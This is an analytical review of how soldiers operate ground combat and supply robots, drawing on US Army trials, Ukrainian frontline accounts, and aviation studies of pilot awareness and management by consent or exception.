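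Before Fort Carson, the Army tested crews in a smaller project called Wingman, in which a robotic Humvee carried a remotely controlled gun. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes four days of gunnery at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018, with one crew of soldiers and one of Marines. The two crews were the first troops to operate the robot.

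Five people in a second Humvee controlled this one robot. A commander authorised each engagement, a scout found targets with a long-range sensor, and two others drove the robot and fired its gun. The fifth, an engineer, drove the Humvee. Each crew did four runs without ammunition, one with blanks and two with live rounds, on the second and last days.

| Score, of 700 | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
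| First run without ammunition | 519 | 477 |
| Last run without ammunition | 677 | 579 |
| First live-fire run | 306 | 178 |
| Last live-fire run | 563 | 327 |

Both crews improved quickly, but they scored much lower with live ammunition, even on the last day, when each crew did both kinds of run. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because in runs without live rounds the commander judged when the crew had hit a target, and it was easier to get credit for a hit that way. The gun also malfunctioned during live fire. On different runs it misfired, jumped as the gunner pulled the trigger, and kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. The engineers who built the system scored 556 in their own live-fire demonstration, about the same as the soldiers' second attempt, so inexperience was not the main limit on the soldiers' score.

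The robot stayed still during live fire because a safety rule kept its wheels blocked while the gun was loaded. These scores, like most of those from Fort Carson, therefore provide little evidence about fighting on the move.

Schaefer and colleagues list 32 problems the crews had during the runs, of which 24 were technical faults and only four were failures of coordination between crew members. In one of the four, the commander had the driver place the robot where the gunner could not turn the gun far enough to the left, and the crew had to repeat the engagement. People sitting in a tank can see which way the gun is pointing relative to the hull, but the Wingman crew had to work this out from separate screens.

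The crews said they could hear each other well but wanted more practice in what to say, since most firefights last only seconds. The scout had no screen showing the shared map and sometimes had to climb back into the vehicle to ask for directions. When the crew lost the link to the robot, they saw an error message with no instructions on what to do next. Several crew members said that losing the link damaged their trust in the robot, and some felt unsafe because the gun was unreliable.

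The crews seem to have distrusted equipment that had failed them rather than automation in general. They asked to use a function on the real vehicle that had worked for them in the simulator, where it turned the gun towards a target the scout had marked. The engineers had left it switched off on the vehicle because it did not point the gun accurately.

A later study with cadets at the US Military Academy used the Wingman simulator to develop better measures of trust and cohesion in such teams. According to the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*, the researchers combined questionnaires with data on behaviour, performance, communication and the body's responses. This would help to answer the question left open at Fort Carson of whether distrust changes what a crew does, which a questionnaire alone cannot show.

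### Twelve robots in Texas

The second large experiment with robotic combat vehicles took place at Fort Hood, Texas, in the summer of 2022. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) describes six control vehicles and twelve robots, three times as many as at Fort Carson, spread over four platoons. Over about five weeks, cavalry soldiers trained with the robots and then used them for reconnaissance and security tasks against other soldiers playing the enemy.

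An opposing force makes a trial more realistic than a firing range, because the enemy can hide, move and attack. An opposing force also makes crews harder to compare, since no two face the same fight. Aliotta's article, written for the Army, does not report scores, trust ratings or how crews talked to each other.

The evidence on trust is second-hand, from a network technician who worked on the robots. The technician said that soldiers were starting to feel comfortable using them for reconnaissance in risky areas, and were talking about using smaller crews. This may be a real change from Fort Carson, where drivers gave the robots nearly the lowest possible ratings. But the Texas soldiers came from a different unit and had different robots, and the technician worked for the organisation that was developing the robots' software. The amount of any improvement in trust is unknown because the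 Texas soldiers were not given the same questionnaire.

According to Aliotta, the Army also learned from Fort Carson that the robots needed a dependable control link, sensors and guns that stay steady on the move, and better automatic driving before they could help a unit much. It found that two people could run a crewed fighting vehicle, but that the technology had to reduce their mental load in long operations. Similarly, a Fort Carson driver told Lacdan that a two-person crew could handle the extra work, but that the pace of working with the all-round cameras was frenetic.

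### The end of the programme and what followed

The Army never put the Robotic Combat Vehicle into service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) reports that the Army first planned light, medium and heavy robots but had cut the plan to a single vehicle by 2024. That year, the Army tested software for driving off road, and an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think".

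In March 2025, Textron learned that its Ripsaw 3 had won the competition to build the vehicle. By early May, the Army had decided to cancel the planned award. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* (2025) quotes an Army source who objected to relying on one company and paying almost $3 million for each robot. The reasons given did not include operators' trust or performance, although weak automatic driving had caused problems for both the soldiers and the programme.

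That August, the Army asked companies about a cheaper robot. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) reports a price limit of $650,000. Soldiers would be able to teleoperate the robot, send it along waypoints, have it follow another vehicle or leave it to keep watch. The Army also turned from its own driving software to commercial products. Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* describes one such project, to fit a light infantry truck with automatic driving. According to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, the companies were to demonstrate their systems in May 2026.

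By July 2026, the Army's main projects for larger ground robots had moved away from armed scouts. Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026) reports that four companies will supply robots to clear paths through minefields and obstacles, and that five others will work on medium-sized supply robots. The Army has also chosen six firms for robots that carry supplies to infantry at the front. Army leaders list fires, meaning long-range weapons and artillery, as a third priority. None of this yet amounts to a large purchase. In Defense Daily's *GM Defense Unveils New UGV* (2026), an executive at one manufacturer says the Army's budget has no visible line for the work.

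The Army has cancelled its purchase of the Robotic Combat Vehicle but still aims to send robots ahead of soldiers. Observers disagree about whether the program has ended. Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* calls it cancelled, while the Congressional Research Service thought in May 2025 that the Army was moving toward a cheaper approach, and Breaking Defense later wrote of a "reboot".

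The workload at Fort Carson is a poor guide to driving a supply robot, because the driver doesn't have to search for an enemy or support a gunner. Terrain is still a problem, however. In April 2026, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division used two ground robots to place explosive charges on obstacles during an exercise in Louisiana, after dozens of drones had attacked the defenders. In Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that the ground robots did their job but needed to be more robust so that they would not get stuck, and that soldiers had to practise driving them.

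### Twelve robots for each operator

The Army has long wanted each operator to run many robots. *Army Robots Go Rolling Along* (Breaking Defense, 2019) reports that Coffman hoped to have one controller for every 12 robots, but not until "2035 or beyond". Defense Daily reported that he told a conference around the same time that the ratio was "very doable" and might come sooner.

Wingman used five people for one robot, and Fort Carson used 12 people for four robots. Both had two people at the controls for each robot. One person in charge of 12 robots would have 24 times as many robots as each operator at Fort Carson.

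By the fan-out formula, an operator who gives each robot 15 seconds of attention at a time can run 12 only if each robot then works alone for 165 seconds. At 20 km/h, that means crossing more than 900 metres of open country without help, even if no two robots ever need help at once. The operator would also have no time to watch the video for enemies or fire the guns.

Later targets were more modest. In October 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *The simpler, the better*, the director of the Army's vehicle research centre said the immediate question was whether one operator could control two robots. Soldiers had told the Army they preferred a mouse and keyboard to an elaborate steering wheel. One was sure this setup would allow control of several robots, though the article gives no test result to support that opinion. A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests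 to enhance, fight with combat units* reported that some robots still needed two soldiers each.

In Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025), Lieutenant General Robert Rasch said he wanted one operator controlling four robots, not four operators controlling one. The Army planned to give two platoons of upgraded robots to soldiers at its National Training Center between October and December 2026. An exercise there would test the ratio better if some crews ran one robot each and others ran four over the same ground.

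There is one hint in the Wingman trials that crews could be smaller. The robot's drivers often felt that they had too little to do and could have taken on more tasks. But the robot was parked much of the time while the gunner worked. If the robot were moving, the driver would be busy just when the gunner also needed help.

### Approving what the robots do

An operator with several robots also has to approve more of their actions. No soldiers complain about this in the accounts of these exercises, probably because the robots did very little on their own that needed approval. Soldiers at Fort Carson drove by hand, and the Wingman crews aimed by hand. The Wingman crews reported no information overload and asked for more information.

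The crews complained that the commander had to go through several menus to mark a target as friendly or hostile, and they asked for the scout to be able to do this too. The soldiers at Fort Bliss worried that a robot that left its planned route to avoid large obstacles would need a lot of oversight. Both comments suggest that soldiers mind the effort each decision takes, but neither comes from someone approving actions for several robots at once.

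The operator's load would grow quickly with the number of robots. If 12 robots each need one decision a minute and the operator takes five seconds over each, approvals fill the whole minute. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a person has meaningful control over a decision only with enough time and information to make it. They suggest making as many of these decisions as possible before the mission, when there is time to think, and keeping the operator free for last-minute changes. A commander might, for example, approve a route and its permitted detours in advance, so that the robot needs further approval only to leave them. However, the commander would then be deciding with older information, which would matter most for firing a weapon.

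## Ground robot crews in the war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, where crews use ground robots every day, it usually takes several soldiers to run one robot, whereas the US Army hopes that one soldier will eventually run several. Ukrainian crews completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, four times as many as in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The main reason for the growth is the FPV drone, a small flying drone that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera. These drones attack almost anything that moves within several kilometres of the front, so robots now cover the last part of journeys that trucks and soldiers used to complete.

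### A supply run near Kharkiv

A reporter for Asia Times followed a crew from Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade through a night's work, which began in a warehouse with a debate about whether to send a robot for a wounded soldier. The unit decided that a rescue was not possible that night and instead planned a supply run and the recovery of another robot that had shut down near the front.

A soldier called Ruslan took the robots forward by van and carried a shotgun to use against drones. Once the supply robot was on the ground, Vitalik drove it and Serhii navigated. It reached the front line in less than an hour, and soldiers came out of a dugout to collect the supplies. On the way back, the team saw the broken-down robot on the road. They sent out a second robot with a hook welded to it, and the driver hooked the stranded one after several attempts. Both robots got back to the van. The next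 night, the team brought out the wounded man and another casualty.

To hook a robot by video, an operator must judge depth, which bomb disposal technicians struggle to do in the last metre. The run also involved a driver, a navigator, an armed escort, a company commander and the engineers who spend about a week adapting each new robot.

### The crew and its links

In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said, "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." According to Defense One (2026), the analyst John Hardie told reporters that ground robots need constant attention because their automatic navigation is still unreliable. Their drivers must also keep in touch with the pilots of the drones overhead. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of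 Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that each additional drone, in the air or on the ground, generally needs another operator. The fan-out of these robots is therefore about 1 at best.

Early crews controlled their robots by radio from dugouts near the front. By mid-2025, an operator with the Khartiia brigade, call sign Jess, could drive robots from the city of Kharkiv, she said in LB.ua's *Drones are much easier to control than a bicycle* (2025). Crews now switch between the Starlink satellite service, radio, fibre-optic cable and mesh networks, in which robots and drones pass signals to each other. One of the 92nd Brigade's robots has 16 connection points and automatically selects the best link.

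Russian crews have fewer options. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, most went back to radio after losing access to Starlink in February 2026, and some have to stay close to the robot, which defeats much of its purpose.

Even a working link can be very poor. Eugene, the company commander in the 92nd Brigade, navigated for a crew that was bringing a casualty across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground. The trip took two and a half hours because Starlink dropped out every five metres. Taken literally, that is 340 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. Most laboratory studies of delay test a picture that arrives late, which operators can learn to allow for. This crew had to stop and restart at each interruption, with a wounded man in the open.

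### What the drone overhead adds

The driver usually sees only the view from the robot's front camera. "We only see the road. We cannot see what is in the sky," an operator with the call sign Sid told Frontliner in *Supply shortages and drone threats*. A small drone overhead can show the driver where the robot is and what lies beyond the next rise, and it can also relay the control signal.

Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb disposal technician, describes the same need in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. In Afghanistan in 2013, he spent nearly 40 minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit. The team could get a wider view only by raising a camera on the mast of its armoured vehicle.

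Crews disagree about how much they need a drone. The 92nd Brigade's operators steer by drone video because jamming often cuts off satellite positioning. Viktor Pavlov, who runs the Third Assault Brigade's robot school, says in *UGV is expensive hardware, but compared to human life, it costs pennies* that a crew with a stable digital link can rely on the robot's front camera alone if it has scouted the route first. One brigade told Kyiv Post that a drone always checks the route ahead of the robot on evacuations.

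In the experiments on mixed teams, people who controlled both a ground robot and a drone sometimes ignored one of them. Ukrainian crews avoid this by giving the drone to a separate pilot, but the pilot and driver then have to talk, often while the driver is trying to steer around a hole. None of these accounts describes how often this communication fails.

### Supply, evacuation, mines and assault

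Supply and evacuation make up the largest share of the work, although estimates vary. The Insider quotes an army officer who puts them at 47% of missions, with about 25% for engineering and the rest for combat and special tasks. Bidochko writes that they account for about 95% of tasks in the Third Assault Brigade, and combat for 2%. The brigade has a large supply operation, which may explain some of the difference, and the officer may also be counting different units or defining a mission differently.

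Evacuating the wounded is probably the hardest driving task. Jess drives over potholes when carrying cargo but has to avoid every bump with a wounded person aboard. If she stops to plan a way around a hole, the casualty may fear that something has gone wrong. Some crews now talk to the casualty on the way. According to The Insider, one crew had to calm a soldier who had pulled out a grenade. In another evacuation, the wounded helped the operators by watching for drones and wiping mud off the camera.

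These missions can also take many hours. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away, averaging 2 km/h. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost its link, but the soldier survived. Bidochko does not report how many people shared the driving.

The Termit, a tracked robot, can carry 20 anti-tank mines and drop them by remote control. The head of Tencore, which makes the Termit, says one laid more than 1,500 mines before Russian drones destroyed it. That would take at least 75 full loads, so the robot must have been exceptional or have worked in a quiet sector.

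Assaults get the most publicity. In summer 2025, the Third Assault Brigade sent two robots loaded with explosives against a Russian shelter while its infantry waited about five kilometres away. The first robot blew up the entrance. As the second approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender, and drones led two of the soldiers to Ukrainian lines.

The brigade's strike unit, NC13, also used one robot with a machine gun to hold a position for 45 days. Accounts of the operators' routine differ. The Insider reports that they drove the robot out each morning and back each evening. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that the robot was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours, which suggests that somebody had to watch its video day and night.

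### Losses and who counts them

Nobody has published a full count of ground robot losses. The Insider gives figures from two websites that collect photographs of destroyed equipment, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* reports the Ukrainian military's claim about Russian robot losses. Other figures come from Bidochko and from Mukhina's (2026) *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*.

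| Figure | Who gave it | Interest or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 207 Ukrainian and 71 Russian robots lost by 1 April 2026 | Oryx and Válka.online | Independent, but they count only losses that somebody photographed or filmed |
| 1,306 Russian robots destroyed by early May 2026 | Ukraine's General Staff | A claim about its own enemy |
| Two to five robots lost per day by one brigade, late 2025 | Head of Tencore | Sells robots, and was passing on a customer's figure |
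| Three or four missions per robot near Kupiansk, down from 12 to 15 | Khartiia robot commander | Wants the army to have a different kind of robot |
| Two trips per robot near Pokrovsk, on average | The Insider | Gives no source for the figure |

The photographs leave out most losses, because a brigade that loses two to five robots a day would lose 207 in six to fifteen weeks.

Robot lifetimes are more useful for judging the risk of each trip. If that risk is constant, a robot that lasts two trips on average has about a 50% chance of being lost on each, and one that lasts 12 to 15 missions has about a 7 or 8% chance. Jess's longest-lived robot completed 33 missions, and her shortest-lived one lasted three days. Because robot lifetimes vary so much between places and months, the number of robots a crew loses is a very poor measure of its skill.

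No source breaks down losses by cause, but commanders most often blame enemy fire, mainly FPV drones and mines. Terrain also stops many robots, including Sid's, which got stuck in mud. Eugene mentions electric cables and abandoned power lines that tangle in the tracks. Batteries that should last 20 kilometres run down much faster in mud and snow. A radio specialist known as Flash says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware* that a robot without a control channel either stops or goes out of control.

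Operator error hardly appears in these accounts. The clearest example comes from Andrei Kushniarou, a Da Vinci Wolves commander, who told Euromaidan Press (*As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*) that he had seen crews use the same supply route for half a year, which makes an ambush easy. Jess's robot also moved around the same place for all three days while Russian drone pilots hunted it.

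The causes also overlap. Suppose a driver misjudges a crater, the robot gets stuck, the link drops, and a drone destroys the robot an hour later. The crew would probably report enemy fire as the cause of the loss, although it began with the driver's mistake.

### Training and fatigue

Training ranges from days to months. Pavlov's school offers a five-day basic course and a two-week advanced course that covers maintenance and missions. Both are free for soldiers, and the waiting list is eight months long. In the school's simulator, one trainee drives the robot, another flies the drone, and enemy drones can destroy a badly hidden vehicle. Jess practised for two months alongside someone more experienced. Sid, who is 54, learned that he would be an operator a day before his first deployment and trained for several days near the front. His battery commander rates the soldiers' preparation highly,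 but has an obvious interest in doing so.

New operators also face many kinds of equipment. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that about 200 models are in use and that units have to modify nearly every one. The 93rd Brigade therefore uses only ten models and fits them with its own standard control board.

The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *UGV Operator*, a job advert for an assault regiment, lists stress resilience, finger dexterity and a desire to learn as the requirements. It does not mention spatial ability, which predicted performance in many of the US Army's experiments.

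The evidence on fatigue comes from remarks in interviews. Jess ran three to five missions a day, and in her unit the drivers also maintain the robots and set up their communications. She called this exhausting and said the unit was short of operators. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a driver guiding a robot at about 8 km/h through darkness, snow and ice, and calls every night "exhausting and tense". None of these reports gives the length of a shift, hours of sleep, or how often mistakes happen late in a mission.

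Sid's commander and Jess both describe ground robots as easy to operate, and Jess finds them much easier than flying drones. The crews' exhaustion comes instead from hours of watching, maintenance, and the pressure of having people waiting for the robot.

### What the laboratory did not test

No published study appears to measure the workload, situation awareness, trust or errors of ground robot operators in this war. The interviews show where the older experiments may be a poor guide to how these operators perform.

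In the experiments, the gunners worked in runs of only 15 minutes and the lone fence operators for about an hour. Supply routes in Ukraine now reach 15 to 20 kilometres, Bidochko writes, and robots typically move at up to 15 km/h. Even at that speed, a 20-kilometre route takes two hours and 40 minutes there and back.

Mistakes also have no consequences for the students, whereas a Ukrainian driver may have a wounded comrade on the robot. "It's someone's life," a pilot with the call sign Bot says in AFP's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues*. Fear of hurting the casualty might make drivers more careful, or so slow that a drone finds the robot. An experiment could test the effect on driving by using a fragile load and a simulated drone threat.

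Trust may also work differently in Ukraine. The drivers at Fort Carson gave their robots some of the lowest possible trust ratings, and drove them by hand. Ukrainian crews send out robots that they expect to lose. Six were destroyed trying to reach one wounded soldier before a seventh, which drove 64 kilometres, brought him back after 33 days. The crew has to judge whether each trip is worth risking a robot that costs about $10,000, and a questionnaire about trust would not measure that judgement. Russian units seem to make it differently. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone centre, complained that commanders were afraid to lose expensive robots.

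### Counting only the successes

The October total of 31,398 counts only completed missions. Units log each success in Delta, the military's battlefield software, and earn points that they can spend on equipment. According to UA.News' *Defense Forces' ground units carried out more than 30,000 missions*, specialists verify the missions, which should limit false claims. But without the number of failed attempts, the total doesn't show how often crews succeeded. It could reflect a 90% success rate over about 35,000 attempts or a 50% rate over about 63,000.

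The rise in missions is also weak evidence that crews are getting better. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports 7,511 missions in January and 14,059 in May, while the number of units using robots grew from 117 to 230. Missions per unit therefore changed little, from 64 to 61. Experienced units may have improved while new ones were presumably still learning, but the totals don't separate the two groups.

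Claims about lives saved need even more care. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explains that its figure of 6,000 lives saved counts the people whom robots replaced, for example up to eight soldiers for an attack on a dugout. Many of those soldiers would have survived. Eight people for each of the unit's 400 or so strikes comes to only about 3,200, so the total must include other missions or larger groups.

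Another common figure, a casualty reduction of up to 30%, comes from a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use of robots could achieve, according to Bidochko. The Modern War Institute and Euromaidan Press both report it as a reduction that has already happened.

A fair comparison of driving with and without an overhead drone would not be hard to set up on routine supply runs. Jess's unit visited three positions every day. A unit like that could fly the drone on half of its runs, chosen at random, and drive with only the front camera on the rest. It would have to record every attempt, including why a robot stopped. A few hundred runs could show whether the overhead view helps enough to justify a second person.

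### Lessons for NATO and the United States

Western officers have begun to copy Ukrainian methods. At the Crystal Arrow exercise in Latvia in May 2026, the opposing force used ground robots, and Ukrainian veterans advised on training and tactics. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Andris Brūveris, said in C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) that "we are a little bit behind" because until then his troops had used only flying drones. Bidochko reports that a June 2025 US Army assessment recommended pairing ground robots with drones and giving engineers robots that can clear obstacles.

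Rivero's main advice is to build robots with dependable communications that work smoothly with nearby drones and jammers. Rivero also advises repairing robots near the front. Ukrainian brigades put workshops of 10 to 12 people in their drone battalions, while US bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan sent broken robots back to Massachusetts. Bidochko warns that an army fighting far from home would have to bring all of this with it, including the spares and the communications. The number of people supporting each robot therefore matters more to the United States than to Ukraine, which is defending its own territory.

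Ukrainian experience gives little support to plans to give one operator four robots, at least until robots can cross rough ground reliably without a driver. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the best current practice is out of date in about six months, so an army that based a training course on it would have to rewrite the course twice a year.

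## What aviation and nuclear plant research adds

Researchers have studied airline pilots and control room crews in simulators for decades, and drone operators for more than twenty years. Their results fill some of the gaps in the evidence on ground robots, but only where the jobs are similar. In the most direct comparison of ground and air vehicles, a difference between the tasks can be mistaken for a difference between the vehicles.

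### Watching a car and a drone

At Cranfield University, Wang and colleagues had 18 people watch a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Each vehicle moved alone for about ten seconds, and then up to three others closed in on it at 15 metres a second. Participants had four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each vehicle was coming from, or both. When ready, they pressed a key and reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. They then filled in SART and NASA-TLX. Everyone did three trials with each of the six combinations of vehicle and display.

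| Average rating | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

Participants rated their awareness higher and their workload lower with the car, whichever display they had. Both differences were significant. The paper's text gives an awareness score of 23.69 for the car with screens and vest, but that repeats the vest-only figure. The results table gives 25.45, which fits the separate ratings for demand, supply and understanding, since they add up to about 25.4.

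Those separate ratings also help explain the drone's lower score. With screens only, the drone scored 5.3 points lower than the other vehicle. Participants found the drone's surroundings more demanding, which lowered its score by 5.6 points, and understood them less well, which lowered it by another 2.1. They also gave the drone more attention, which raised its score by 2.4. Most of the gap in "awareness" therefore comes from extra load, although the difference in understanding was also significant.

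The Cranfield result need not conflict with the Israeli studies of drones and a fence patrol, which found navigation harder on the ground. Much of the difficulty of running a ground robot is in the driving, and the Cranfield participants did none. The car drove itself through simulated surroundings with no ditches or mud, and participants only had to notice where other vehicles were coming from. Their task was closer to that of the person who watched the cameras of five fence robots and did nearly as well as two people with one robot.

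The two scenes were also unequal. Vehicles could approach the car from eight positions on one level, and the drone from 14 positions on three levels. Three approaching vehicles could therefore occupy 56 combinations of positions around the car and 364 around the drone. The vest had to signal height as well as direction for the drone, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. A fairer test would use eight positions on one level for both vehicles. If people still rated the drone as harder to watch, flight might be part of the reason.

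The vest results from Cranfield fit the gunner experiments except on workload. The vest's vibrating cues improved awareness but left workload unchanged, whereas the vibrating belt lowered the gunners' workload. The gunners were doing three jobs at once, so they had more to gain from a cue for when to look. In both experiments, the cues were always right.

### Pilots who look at the wrong mode and do nothing

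An airliner's autopilot has many modes, such as one that holds the aircraft's altitude and one that follows a planned path down towards the airport. Small labels on the main display show which modes are active. The pilot chooses some modes, but the computer also switches between them by itself. A pilot who misses a switch may expect the aircraft to do something it will not do.

In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected mode changes, or about 3%. The figure seems to come from an experiment that Mumaw (2000) described in *What's it doing now?*, at a conference just after the pilots had flown it. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator. An experimenter sat in the other seat, and an eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked. The researchers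 displayed an incorrect mode label three times during the flight.

Nadine Sarter, one of the researchers, reports the results in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each wrong label, and a pilot realised that a label was wrong only once. Three labels seen by 10 to 12 pilots each would make about 32 sightings, so the figure of one in 32 probably counts only the times a pilot looked at a wrong label, out of 60 opportunities. If so, the two reports describe a single result and are not separate evidence.

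This result is less alarming because the false labels did not affect how the aircraft flew, so pilots who checked its height and speed would have found nothing wrong. However, the flight also included a real problem, because changing the cruising altitude put the autopilot into a mode in which it would not start the descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots had the right mode before the point where the descent should have begun. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

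Some pilots therefore did not look at the label, while others looked but did not understand what it meant for the next part of the flight. A brighter label might help the first group but not the second. Mumaw had argued that airlines taught pilots how to use each mode but too little about why it existed and when to choose it, and expected them to learn the rest on the job. But pilots got too little feedback in flight to work out the rules for themselves.

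The pilots looked at the mode labels for only 2.5% of the flight, for an average of 0.4 seconds at a time. They preferred to watch what the aircraft was doing. In another experiment that Sarter reviews, five pilots stopped six times during simulated flights and recalled what the instruments had shown. They remembered altitude, speed and position well, but often recalled only that some mode was active, not which one.

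Estimates of how many mode changes pilots miss depend on what counts as a miss. Björklund and colleagues (2006) tracked the eyes of 12 pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London and recorded 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at 47% of the new mode labels within 10 seconds and another 13% within 20 seconds, but never looked at the remaining 40%. They looked at changes made by the computer about as often as at changes they had made themselves. A Flight Safety Foundation magazine article (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots did not detect 30 to 40% of changes, even though a green box appears briefly around each new label.

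These shares are far lower than the 97% in the experiment with wrong labels because most mode changes are correct and expected. Not looking at one of those does little harm. The 97% figure is more relevant to safety, but it comes from 20 pilots and three false labels.

A second person helps a little. On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. In the Amsterdam flights, monitoring pilots looked at 65% of mode changes, compared with 56% for flying pilots. In a NASA experiment with ten crews, the monitoring pilot glanced at the mode labels about every 4 seconds and the flying pilot every 9.5 seconds. Similarly, people in the fence patrol who did not have to drive found more hazards.

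Comparing displays can also expose a fault. In one simulator study, the airspeed on one pilot's display slowly drifted away from the airspeed on the other's. Among the 12 pilots, those who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found the problem sooner. A ground robot's crew could similarly compare the robot's position on the map with a drone's picture, if someone has time to look at both.

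### Pilots who keep to an old plan

Besides mode changes, pilots have to notice changes outside the aircraft, such as a storm moving across the route. In an experiment by Muthard and Wickens that Chen and colleagues describe, pilots noticed only about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise the flight plan. On nearly a third of trials, they carried on with a plan that no longer suited the conditions.

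The two figures are hard to reconcile, because pilots who missed 70% of the changes should have kept to bad plans more often than reported. Some pilots may have changed their route for other reasons, or some trials may not have contained a relevant change. The more useful result for robot crews is that pilots with an unreliable planning aid kept to bad plans more often than pilots with no aid. The RoboLeader experiments with unreliable advice could not test this because every participant had an agent.

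The US National Transportation Safety Board found a similar pattern in real accidents. According to 1994 figures that Chen and colleagues cite, failure to revise the flight plan caused nearly two-thirds of accidents resulting from poor decisions by pilots.

### Consent and exception in the air

In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter on how much automation should do without their approval, most airline pilots preferred management by consent, which leaves them in control. They preferred management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload, or were handling a complex or unimportant task.

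Requiring pilots to approve the automation's proposals did not guarantee that they checked them. In a 2001 simulator study by Olson and Sarter, pilots under time pressure often had difficulty spotting conflicts in a proposal before they accepted it, especially if the automation did more than they expected. A platoon's robot operator could similarly approve a detour without noticing that it also changes where the robot will stop.

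Drone researchers have compared the two methods directly, and their results disagree. In 2002, Ruff and colleagues had people control one, two or four simulated drones and attack targets. With consent, participants destroyed more targets per missile and their drones took less damage than with manual control or exception. They were also most aware of the situation with consent, followed by manual control and then exception. However, when the automation was right 95% of the time instead of always, people using consent had a higher workload than people using exception, because they double-checked its proposals.

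Two years later, Ruff and colleagues repeated the comparison with two or four drones and software that proposed new routes and identified targets. This time, management by consent was not significantly better than management by exception. When participants had less time, their workload stayed about the same under consent but rose under exception, which the researchers had expected to reduce it. Participants hardly used the automation in either condition, so the experiment had little chance of finding a difference between the two methods.

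Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, ran the third comparison. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four drones that had to strike targets within set time windows. The drones flew themselves in every condition, and only the help with scheduling varied:

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
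| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also marked busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them |
| Super-active | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it, with up to 30 seconds' warning |

Chen and colleagues treat the active version as the closest to consent, and report that people using it performed worst when the plan changed often. This looks like the opposite of Ruff's first result, but it is better evidence about bad advice than about consent. The active version dealt with one clash at a time, so moving one strike could cause another clash later. Cummings and Mitchell found that people given these suggestions became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule and kept asking for delays. The software also never acted on the operator's approval, which is the essential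 step in management by consent.

People with the super-active version perceived and understood the situation best, but they were not the best at predicting what would happen next. They also destroyed more targets by mistake than people with less automation. Such mistakes are the main danger of management by exception, because an operator who is slow or inattentive in effect approves the action. A mistake may waste a trip if the robot carries supplies, or kill a civilian if it is armed.

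All three experiments are small or hard to interpret. Each participant in the last one flew only two half-hour sessions, so each version probably had just three people. Still, all three indicate that neither method is better for every job. The choice depends on how good the automation's proposals are, how much time the operator has, and how much harm a missed veto would cause.

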